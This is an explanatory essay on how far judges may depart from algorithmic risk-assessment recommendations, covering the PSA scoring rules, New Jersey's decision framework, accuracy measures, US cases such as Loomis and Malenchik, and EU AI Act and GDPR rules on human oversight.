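# How far a judge may depart from a risk-assessment algorithm, and whether the law can fix that limit in advance

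## Risk scores, cut-offs and recommendations

A risk-assessment tool is a formula or model that uses recorded facts to estimate how likely a person is to miss court or to offend again. American judges receive its results when deciding whether to release or jail a defendant before trial, and judges in several countries also receive such results at sentencing. The results often come with a recommendation for release, release with conditions, or detention. The law normally leaves the decision to the judge, but it seldom settles how much weight she should give the recommendation. This leaves open when she may, must, or must not depart from it.

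The law sometimes requires a judge to depart from a recommendation. In New Jersey, a court can hold a defendant before trial only if the prosecutor files a motion for detention. Without that motion, the judge must release the defendant even if the recommendation is against release, as the New Jersey Judiciary explained to the state legislature in 2026. A judge would be barred from departing if a statute made the recommendation binding, or if her only ground for departing was one the law rules out, such as race. In most cases departure is neither required nor banned, and how far a judge may depart depends a good deal on what goes into the recommendation.

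### From recorded facts to a score

The process from file to courtroom has six stages: recorded facts, a score, a risk category, a decision framework (the table or rule that turns scores into advice), a recommendation, and the judge's decision. In *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, Ugwudike traces the method behind the early stages to 1928, when Burgess searched parole records for facts associated with success or failure and built a prediction tool from them.

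The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial tool, is a convenient example because its scoring rules are public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed it in 2013, and *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* reports that it was based on data from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. The tool uses nine facts about a person's age, charge and record to predict three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The weights below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that helps courts use the tool.

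| Recorded fact | Points: missed court date | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | none | 2 | none |
| Current charge is violent | none | none | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour (lesser crime) conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction |
| Earlier felony (serious crime) conviction | counted in the row above | 1 | counted in the row above |
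| Earlier violent convictions | none | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | none |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | none | none |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | none | 2 | none |

The points for a missed court date and for a new arrest then convert to separate scales from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. Four or more points for violence produce a flag.

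In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 30-year-old man for theft. He has an earlier charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date from last year. On the scale for missing court, he gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date, and these four points convert to a score of 4. On the scale for a new arrest, the same facts give him three, one and one points, and the total of five also converts to a score of 4. His violence total is two, which is too low for a flag. Software calculates the scores, because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to do so by hand. The document also forbids courts to merge the three results into one and requires every report to show the nine facts.

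Even at this stage, people have made choices that data could not make for them. The tool predicts arrests rather than crimes, and it counts arrests by summons as well as those that end in custody. A missed hearing counts only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. The boundaries between scores also matter a good deal for people near them. If the defendant were 22 and had the same record, he would have seven points for a new arrest and a score of 5. If his missed court date were a little more than two years old, he would have four points and a score of 3.

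Like most risk-assessment tools, the PSA is simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in judicial decisions, found that most tools now in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, in which a computer works out the form of the model from the data. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The review found only one working exception, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combined many decision trees. More complex models may add little here, because they do best with rich material such as images or text, and a criminal record comes down to a handful of numbers.

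COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the tool that dominates public debate, probably has much the same structure. It is a commercial product of the company Equivant, and some American courts and prison services use it to predict recidivism, a return to crime. According to the R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, it draws on criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation. Equivant keeps the specifics secret, so outsiders cannot check the structure, but attempts to reconstruct the formula, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, suggest a weighted sum.

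### From a score to a recommendation

PSA scores do not by themselves direct a judge to release or detain anyone, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*. Recommendations come from a decision framework that local officials write.

The New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps and uses the grid that combines the two scores only at the ninth. Under earlier steps, some cases receive "No Release Recommended" without use of the grid. These include cases with a charge that carries life imprisonment, certain gun charges, a score of 6 on either scale, a violence flag together with a violent charge, or two earlier arrests with charges still pending. None of those steps applies to the invented defendant. His two scores of 4 fall in a yellow cell of the grid, which means level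 2 pretrial monitoring, with one phone call and one meeting a month. At 22 he would have been on level 3, with a call and a meeting every other week. With the older missed date he would have been on level 1, with a monthly call and no meetings.

With the same record but a different charge, he could get a different recommendation. If the police had arrested him for having a handgun without a permit, a later step would raise him from level 2 to level 3. If they had arrested him for possessing a machine gun, the recommendation would be against release. His scores for missing court and for a new arrest would stay at 4 whatever the charge, because neither score uses the current charge. But a charge of serious assault would add two points to his violence total, bringing it to four and producing the flag. The flag and the violent charge together would lead to a recommendation against release.

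Politics has shaped this list of charges. The New Jersey Attorney General (2017) complained that several gun charges produced neither a flag nor advice against release unless the defendant had a serious record or another qualifying charge, and asked the courts to change that. In 2022 the legislature required a recommendation against release for specified gun charges (New Jersey Judiciary, 2022). This changed the advice for people with those charges without changing anyone's estimated risk. The legislature created two new burglary offences in October 2024, and within weeks the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) issued an order on them. The courts added both offences to the framework.

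An automatic recommendation to detain does not always lead to detention. In the year to June 2025, New Jersey recorded 146 charges under gun statutes on the mandatory list for which detention was legally possible because the charges came by warrant. Courts detained the defendants in 74 of them, about half. The New Jersey Judiciary could not tell how often prosecutors had asked for detention, or how many of the charges belonged to the same person, so the figure does not measure how often judges departed from the recommendation.

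Other places turn the same scores into different advice. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* assigns a defendant with two 4s to the middle of three release levels, with a check-in at least twice a month, which is close to New Jersey's recommendation. For a defendant with two 6s, New Jersey's framework recommends against release, while Boone County's matrix assigns release with a weekly check-in. In a matrix from the City of New Orleans, two 4s put a defendant at risk level 4 out of 5, and a violence flag adds a level.

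The PSA's sponsors now side with Boone County. In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research urges courts to drop recommendations of detention, automatic increases for particular charges, and even the colours orange and red, which can alarm a judge needlessly. It objects that the automatic increases undermine the research behind the tool and that the law calls for decisions fitted to the individual. The initiative's guide to the matrix does offer some support for the increases, because a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, and the matrix alone would attach few conditions to his release. The increases are easier to defend as a judgement about what is at stake if the prediction is wrong than as a correction to the prediction. Officials should then defend them on that ground, and accept that a judge can weigh the stakes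 differently without disputing the statistics.

### Agreeing with the prediction and rejecting the advice

A prediction is a claim about how often something happens among people with a certain record, and later events can show it to be wrong. A recommendation also includes a view about how much risk justifies a given loss of liberty, which arrest counts cannot refute.

A judge can accept an algorithm's prediction and still reject its recommendation. Among defendants whom courts released in 2021, 2022 and 2023, the New Jersey Judiciary found new violent charges against 17.1, 15.8 and 20.3 per cent of those with a violence flag, and against about 8 per cent of those without one. The flag therefore goes with roughly double the risk, but about four in five flagged defendants picked up no new violent charge. Two judges may accept these figures and disagree about whether a risk of one in five or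 six is enough to justify jail before trial. Low scores have also come with advice to detain in New Jersey, and a judge who releases such a defendant departs from the recommendation while agreeing with the scores.

At sentencing the distance grows, because a judge there also weighs deterrence and what the offender deserves, and a risk score measures neither.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research prefers to avoid the word "recommendation". It calls the levels in its matrix "presumptive", meaning a starting point that local officials think right for a typical person with those scores when there is no further information. The change of name is sensible, but a judge who orders something else still departs from what the table prescribes, and the new name does not settle when she may do so.

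### How researchers measure accuracy

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of how well a risk model works. If fewer than 5 per cent of arrested people reoffend, a model that predicts "no offence" for everybody is right more than 95 per cent of the time but identifies none of the people who reoffend.

Researchers mostly report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. If one person who missed court and one who did not are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the tool gave the higher score to the one who missed court, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC covers every possible cut-off, so researchers can test the tool without choosing one first.

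Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. This means that when the tools compare a person who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, they give the wrong person the higher risk score 27 to 36 percent of the time. For nine tools used in sentencing, the AUC range was 0.42 to 0.82, narrowing to 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Sonoma County (2023), which tested the PSA on its own cases, cites a common scale that rates 0.64 to 0.70 as "good" and 0.71 or higher as "excellent". Judges should know that a tool rated "excellent" on this scale may still give the wrong person the higher score in more than a quarter of pairs.

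AUC depends only on the order in which a tool ranks people, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. But a judge needs to know how high the risk is, and the relevant measure is calibration. If a tool is calibrated, about 10 per cent of the people to whom it assigns a 10 per cent risk will reoffend. Any cut-off based on weighing harms, such as the harm of a new crime against the harm of needless detention, needs calibrated probabilities. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report calibration.

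The same score can stand for different risks in different places. In Boone County's matrix, people with the top score for a new arrest have a 30 per cent likelihood of being arrested. In New Jersey, between 58 and 66 per cent of released defendants with the top score faced a new charge. Part of the gap must come from differences in what each place counts and for how long. New Jersey followed people for up to 22 months, while a pandemic backlog was delaying trials. Still, a judge who assumed that a "6" meant the same risk in both places would be badly wrong. According to the initiative's guide, a court that adopts the PSA does not know what its scores mean locally until it has collected its own data.

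The tool sometimes fails in a new place. Joy (2023), in *Retrospective Study for the Use of the Arnold Public Safety Assessment*, tested it on people who faced felony charges in Vermont in 2016 and 2017. The tool predicted none of its three outcomes accurately, and Joy advised against adopting it. Gaps in the records may be part of the reason, since official data showed missed court dates for only 11 per cent of the group and the true figure is probably higher. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates than in studies of crime, because many crimes go unreported and arrests depend on how much policing there is. That is reasonable in general, but Vermont's records of missed court dates were probably incomplete too.

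### What the judge knows and the tool lacks

A risk score describes a group, while the judge has an individual defendant in front of her. According to Ugwudike, a score indicates that some people who fit a profile may reoffend, but it cannot establish that the defendant is one of them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the difference in simple notation. The tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts and *f* for the formula. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). She has the recorded facts too, along with *U*, facts that never enter the tool, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The term *ε* is noise, such as her fatigue or the defendant's manner, which can sway her but carries little information about the risk. *U* is her private information and the most obvious reason for letting her depart from the tool's prediction at all.

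Much private information is already on file, and it need not be secret or subtle. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017) lists matters that the PSA leaves out: a defendant's juvenile record, details of the present offence that point to special danger, the strength of the prosecution's case, charges and convictions in other states, gang ties, drug dependence and mental illness. Some of these are reasons for caution, but others, such as a weak prosecution case, could count in the defendant's favour.

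A judge can depart from a recommendation by being stricter or more lenient. The New Jersey framework recommended level 2 monitoring for the invented defendant, so ordering electronic monitoring would be stricter, and releasing him on only his promise to return would be more lenient. The direction of a departure does not show the judge's reason for it. A judge who orders electronic monitoring may have learned that the defendant had threatened a witness, may tolerate less risk than the officials who filled in the grid, or may simply be irritated with him. A rule that limits departures by number or direction does not distinguish between these reasons.

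## American rules against letting the score decide the case

American courts have mostly limited how far a judge may follow a risk score, while leaving her free to depart from it. Under the usual rule, she may consider the score but must not let it determine the outcome, and she needs other reasons to support a decision that agrees with it. Most of the law comes from appeals against sentences, and the leading case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

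### The Loomis case

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

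The judge received a pre-sentence report, an account of the defendant's background, with COMPAS results attached. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its 1-to-10 scales, which covered pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The report also included a caution that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools. The two consecutive sentences totalled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision afterwards.

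Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

Loomis first complained that he could not check the accuracy of his scores, because Northpointe, as Equivant was then called, kept the formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his number of earlier arrests, and that he could correct any errors and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. This answered only part of his complaint, because he could check whether the tool had counted his arrests correctly but not whether it gave them too much weight.

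He also claimed a right to an individual sentence, and argued that a judge could not give him one by relying on data about groups. The court accepted that using COMPAS as the determinative factor would raise a due process problem, but held that a score considered along with other factors gives the judge fuller information. It noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with such a tool in about 10 per cent of cases and encourages them to override it. The court expected judges to use their discretion in the same way, but set no standard for when they should depart from the score.

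Loomis last complained that COMPAS takes the defendant's sex into account, though the parties disagreed about how. The court reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would be inaccurate for both. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

Loomis lost, but the court restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of supervision, but not to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

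These permitted and forbidden uses are hard to keep apart. A judge who diverts a low-risk offender from prison has used the score to determine whether he goes there. Perhaps the court meant that a score may be used to keep people out of prison but not to send them there. But using the score to decide whether a defendant can be supervised safely can also lead to prison. When prison is the alternative to probation, a judge who finds a defendant too dangerous for probation has in effect decided to imprison him. So in practice much depends on the meaning of "determinative".

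The court also ordered that every pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores list these limits and give five warnings:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
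- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- The developer intended it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The court wanted officials to revise this list as the evidence changed.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge said at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same one without COMPAS, and that the scores had only reinforced what he already thought. The defence did not argue that the other factors were too weak to support the sentence. The court concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight, although at sentencing he had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation.

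Two justices in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack objected that the majority had sometimes used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. Citing dictionary definitions, she wrote that to rely on something is to depend on it or place full confidence in it, while to consider something is to observe, contemplate or weigh it. She concluded that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it for the sentence. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

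### Indiana's line between length and manner

Six years earlier, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court had set a related limit, though with more enthusiasm for the tools. Malenchik, who was 20, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He received six years, two of them suspended. The probation department had given him 41 points, a high-risk score, on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which covers criminal record, work, family, companions, attitudes and several other matters. A second questionnaire indicated a high probability of substance dependence, and the judge mentioned both results twice at the hearing.

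The court held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, that is, it does not count as a reason for a heavier or lighter sentence. A judge may not use it to set the total length of a sentence. She may use it when deciding how the offender will serve the sentence, for example whether to suspend part of it, what probation should involve, and which treatment he needs.

The court's reason was that much of the LSI-R depends on the assessor's judgement. The assessor must decide, for instance, how much "need for improvement" the offender has in several areas of life, and a judge who has heard the evidence may see the same facts differently. According to its manual, the tool also has no role in setting the just penalty. But within these limits, the court said that judges should consider the scores where possible. It rejected the Indiana Court of Appeals' view that relying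 on a scoring model to determine a sentence is an abuse of discretion.

The distinction between a sentence's length and how it is served is clearer than Wisconsin's rule, but it still lets a score considerably affect an offender's liberty. If a judge suspends two years of a six-year sentence because of a low score, the sentence is still six years, but the offender spends less time in prison.

On the same day, the Indiana Supreme Court decided *J.S. v. State* (2010). J.S., who had been convicted of child molesting, complained that the judge had not counted a relatively low LSI-R score as mitigation. According to Case Clips (2010), a digest from the Indiana Office of Court Services, the Supreme Court found no error in the judge's decision to disregard the score, so the rule does not protect a defendant from a judge who ignores a favourable score.

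### Iowa's demand for objections and evidence

Iowa's courts have said much less about how much weight a score may carry than about what a defendant must do to challenge it. In *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018), the sentencing judge had used two tools that estimate sexual reoffending, according to a case summary by Midpage. The Court of Appeals found this an abuse of discretion because no statute or administrative rule specifically authorised risk tools at sentencing, and the state asked the Iowa Supreme Court to review the decision. The Supreme Court did not decide whether using the tools violated due process, because Gordon had not raised the point at sentencing. It ruled the same way that day in the cases of two other defendants, Guise and Buesing. Douglas Berman, a law professor quoted in the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn't) on Risk Assessments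 at Sentencing* (2018), described the court as dodging the question.

*State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (Iowa Supreme Court, 2018) shows how little a judge may know about a risk-assessment tool. Guise had kicked down his former girlfriend's door, violating a no-contact order. Under a plea agreement, the prosecutor recommended a suspended sentence with probation. The pre-sentence report mentioned a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised but gave only its conclusion, that Guise needed supervision "at an intensive level". The judge referred to that conclusion, among other reasons, when she rejected the agreement and sent him to prison for up to ten years.

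Justice Appel agreed that Guise had objected too late, but he worried that nothing in the record showed what the tool measured or whether anyone had tested it in Iowa. If it counted arrests that led to no conviction, a sentencing judge who used the score could be relying indirectly on facts that the judge may not use directly. He added that defendants usually see the report only a few days before the hearing, while a serious challenge needs an expert and several weeks. A defendant in custody might have to spend those weeks in jail, even if he had a good chance of probation.

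In *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court ruled on part of the merits, holding that risk tools are, on their face, "pertinent information" that a judge may consider. The judge may also consider the investigator's recommendation, but it does not bind her.

In 2019, the legislature amended the law to require judges in some robbery cases to consider a validated risk assessment, along with the offender's record and the harm to victims, when setting the minimum share of the sentence that he must serve. In *State of Iowa v. Martin*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in 2024, that minimum could be between 50 and 70 per cent of a 25-year term, and the tool rated Martin as high risk for violence. His lawyer objected that he could not challenge a bare conclusion. The sentencing judge replied that she could give the rating only minimal weight, because she did not know what it was based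 on either. She chose 70 per cent, mainly because of the harm the robbery had done.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a score if the defendant had notice of it and produced no evidence of "some actual unsoundness" in the tool. Martin had about two months to prepare and could have called the report's author as a witness. Wisconsin requires the report to disclose known weaknesses of COMPAS, whereas Iowa expects the defendant to find and prove a tool's weaknesses. This difference matters a lot to a defendant who cannot afford an expert.

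Later decisions leave Iowa's trial judges considerable discretion over risk assessments. In *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), the Iowa Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing for a man who complained that his judge had not recognised the court's discretion to consider a risk assessment. In Ryan Allen's case (2025), the same court upheld the use of a tool that counted his unemployment before prison, although he now had a job in prison.

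### Bans on a score as the sole basis

Some legislatures have written a similar limit into pretrial law. Illinois courts may not deny pretrial release based solely on a risk-assessment tool, and they may not detain someone based on any single factor alone. New Jersey has a narrower rule about recommendations based only on the charge.

A rule that the score may not be the "sole" basis for a decision is easier to satisfy than a rule that it may not be "determinative". Suppose a judge detains a man because of his high score and adds that he once missed a court date. The score is no longer the sole basis, even if she would never have detained him for the missed date alone. A ban on sole reliance therefore still lets a judge give the score most of the weight.

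### Whether a score can matter without deciding

There is a simple argument that the Loomis rule leaves a score no legitimate role in the choice between prison and probation:

1. The judge must have factors, apart from the score, that independently support the sentence.
2. Either those factors would have led her to the same sentence without the score, or they would not.
3. If they would have, the score made no difference and was redundant.
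4. If they would not have, the score tipped the balance.
5. A factor that tips the balance determines the outcome, which the rule forbids.

On this argument, a judge can obey the rule only when the score is useless to her.

The fifth step is the weak one, because a factor can add weight without being enough on its own. Suppose a judge refuses probation when her reasons against it total at least 10 points. She gives 5 points to the seriousness of the crime, 4 to the defendant's history and 2 to his risk score, for a total of 11. Without the score, the total would be 9 and he would get probation. But he would also get probation if she left out either the seriousness of the crime or his history. Each of the three factors was necessary and none was sufficient, so it would be odd to single out the smallest as the one that determined the sentence.

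This reply seems right, and it keeps the rule from contradicting itself. But on this reading the rule forbids little, because a score may still tip every close case, where it was most likely to matter. European law has a broader test, which can cover a decision that relies heavily on a score even when a person formally makes the decision.

Chief Justice Roggensack's distinction does not settle which reading is correct. By her definitions, a judge may "weigh" the score but may not let the sentence "depend" on it. Yet any factor a judge weighs will sometimes change the sentence, and in those cases the sentence does depend on it. The majority did not settle the matter either. It asked for other factors that support the sentence, which the judge in the example could supply. But it was then reassured by the trial judge's statement that COMPAS had changed nothing, and the judge in the example would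 fail that stricter test.

The word "independently" raises a further difficulty. Loomis's criminal history was one of the factors supporting his sentence, and according to Northpointe's guide, which the court cited, COMPAS risk scores come largely from criminal history. A judge who cites both may be counting the same arrests twice. The Indiana court saw no problem with such overlap, since evidence at sentencing often repeats itself. That is a fair answer when two witnesses describe the same event, because each makes it less likely that the other is mistaken, but a score calculated from a criminal record does not confirm the record in that way. It can help the judge assess how much the record should worry her, which may be valuable, but to accept it she has to trust the formula's weights, and the rule was supposed to limit that kind of deference.

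### What an appeal court can see

From the hearing transcript and the case file, an appeal court can catch a judge who gives the score as her only reason, or who says that it left her no choice. It would have much more trouble catching a judge who let the score decide and then listed the defendant's record and the seriousness of the crime. She could easily find such reasons, because a defendant with a high score will usually have a record that she can cite. Her transcript could be identical to that of a judge who reached her decision first and glanced at the score afterwards.

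Even when a judge gives reasons honestly, the transcript may not make them clear. At Malenchik's hearing, the court reporter's punctuation left the Indiana justices unsure what the judge had said about the tools. He may have said that the risk of recidivism was quite high according to the two scores, which would use them as evidence of danger. Or he may have ended the sentence at "quite high" and then said that, according to the scores, there were a number of things to do, which would use them to plan treatment. The court was drawing a similar distinction. The justices upheld the sentence without deciding which he had said, because he had other reasons for it.

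Asking the judge afterwards is not much better. The Loomis judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but he said so at a hearing on whether that sentence should stand, when he already knew the objection to it. He may well have been right, but nobody can rerun the sentencing without the score, and people are not always good at telling what influenced them. In Wisconsin, a challenge is harder still because the defendant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor.

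The judge in Martin's case left a better record. She said how little weight she was giving the score, why, and what mattered more. Justice Abrahamson's proposal would make similar records routine. An appeals court could then check whether a judge had understood the tool, though it would still have to rely on the judge's own account of how much the score had influenced the decision.

### What the warnings do

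If an appeal court cannot easily detect undue deference, the written warnings have to prevent it. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača 2021) tested whether they do. The researchers showed fifty past cases to 878 lay people in the United States who had jury experience. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended over the next two years. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to reoffend, stated their confidence and decided whether to grant bail.

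The Wisconsin warnings changed the participants' estimates and their confidence, but not their decisions on bail. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings into plainer language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. The warnings still had no effect on bail decisions in a version where participants saw the machine's prediction without first making a decision of their own. A larger share of violent cases made no difference either.

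A warning can change an estimate without changing the decision, possibly because most of the changes did not cross the point at which a participant would refuse bail. Someone who refuses bail when the risk is 50 per cent or higher will still refuse it if their estimate falls from 70 to 60 per cent.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried stronger measures. Giving participants feedback on the right answers and rewarding them for reaching those answers had a small effect that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Adding strong graphical warnings made the effect significant, and participants followed the advice less often. But they followed it less when it was closer to the truth, so their judgments got worse.

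The participants were lay people deciding about bail on paper, whereas Wisconsin's warnings are for judges at sentencing, who have more experience and much more information about the defendant. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) makes a similar point about studies that ask lay people for predictions, but argues that they can still reveal general patterns in how people use machine advice. The experiment gives reason to doubt that the warnings work with judges, though it does not prove that they fail. The result is not very surprising, because the warnings are the same in every case. They may lead a judge to trust all scores a little less, but they cannot help her recognise which ones are wrong.

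## European and international rules on a judge's right to disregard a tool

European law protects a judge's power to reject a score more directly than the American cases do, but it provides no test for when to use it. The main instrument, the AI Act (European Union, 2024), regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses and places duties on those who make or use "high-risk" systems. Data protection law separately limits the decisions people may leave to machines.

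### What the AI Act bans and what it calls high-risk

Article 5(1)(d) of the Act bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their behaviour. The ban therefore leaves much crime prediction lawful, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out. It also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts.

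Most courtroom tools profile defendants, but the ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets "solely" narrowly. Its examples of permitted systems include one that scores young suspects in police detention and one that helps probation officers advise on parole. The Commission reasons that these predictions do not rest solely on profiling, because an arrest or a conviction already connects the person to a crime. On this reading, the ban hardly affects criminal courts, because every defendant there has at least been charged.

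This reasoning is open to question, because a conviction verifies a past offence, while the tool predicts a future one, possibly from the person's profile alone. The exception also refers to "involvement" in a crime, which fits an investigation better than a forecast. But the Act lists reoffending tools among the permitted high-risk uses, so its drafters cannot have meant to ban them all.

That list is Annex III, and two of its entries could cover a judge's risk-assessment tool. One concerns tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending for law enforcement, and the European Commission places criminal courts' recidivism tools there. The other concerns systems that help a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and a system can fall under it even if it doesn't recommend a decision.

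The high-risk label depends on a system's purpose, so a developer cannot avoid it by promising that a human will decide. Some systems are exempt if they do only narrow or preparatory work, such as checking a probation officer's form for missing answers. A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption.

It is less clear whether a simple points table like the PSA is an "AI system" at all. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. Such a table resembles both, because researchers derived its weights from data and then fixed them.

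### The power to disregard an output

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. She must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

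These provisions would make it unlawful to supply a court with a high-risk tool whose output the judge could not reject. But Article 14 regulates product design and does not specify what would justify a departure from the output. A tool could therefore comply fully with Article 14 whether the judge using it followed every score or ignored them all. English sentencing guidelines, by contrast, bind a judge unless following them would be contrary to the interests of justice.

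For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the drafters included no similar step for risk scores. One good reason to leave open when a judge may disregard a score is that bail and sentencing belong largely to national law, and a product regulation is not the natural place to decide when a judge should release someone.

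Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The Wisconsin warnings did not change bail decisions in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, so it is unclear how much this awareness helps.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The ban in Article 5(1)(d) is in force, but the duty to provide human oversight is not. That duty is one of the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

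| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | 2 February 2025 |
| Oversight and other high-risk duties for new tools under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for tools already in use by public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant redesign |

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the bans began in August 2026. A European judge cannot yet invoke Article 14 to reject a score, so she must rely on her ordinary judicial powers. The article may apply last to the tools that courts already use.

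The European Union's July amendments also softened a duty that already applies. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. A court can meet this duty by offering a training course, even if some judges finish it unsure what a score means.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if those decisions are based solely on automated processing. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule by having a person sign off on whatever the computer produces.

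SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender could not explain it because it had not calculated it. Loomis faced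 a similar gap with COMPAS.

Unlike the American bans on sole reliance, this test can still catch a lender that looks at an applicant's salary as well.

### Whether that test could reach a judge

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR, covers the authorities' use of personal data to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on the person or significantly affect them. States may authorise such decisions by law if they provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Because the directive and the GDPR both use the word "solely", a court could read them the same way, though *SCHUFA* did not decide that.

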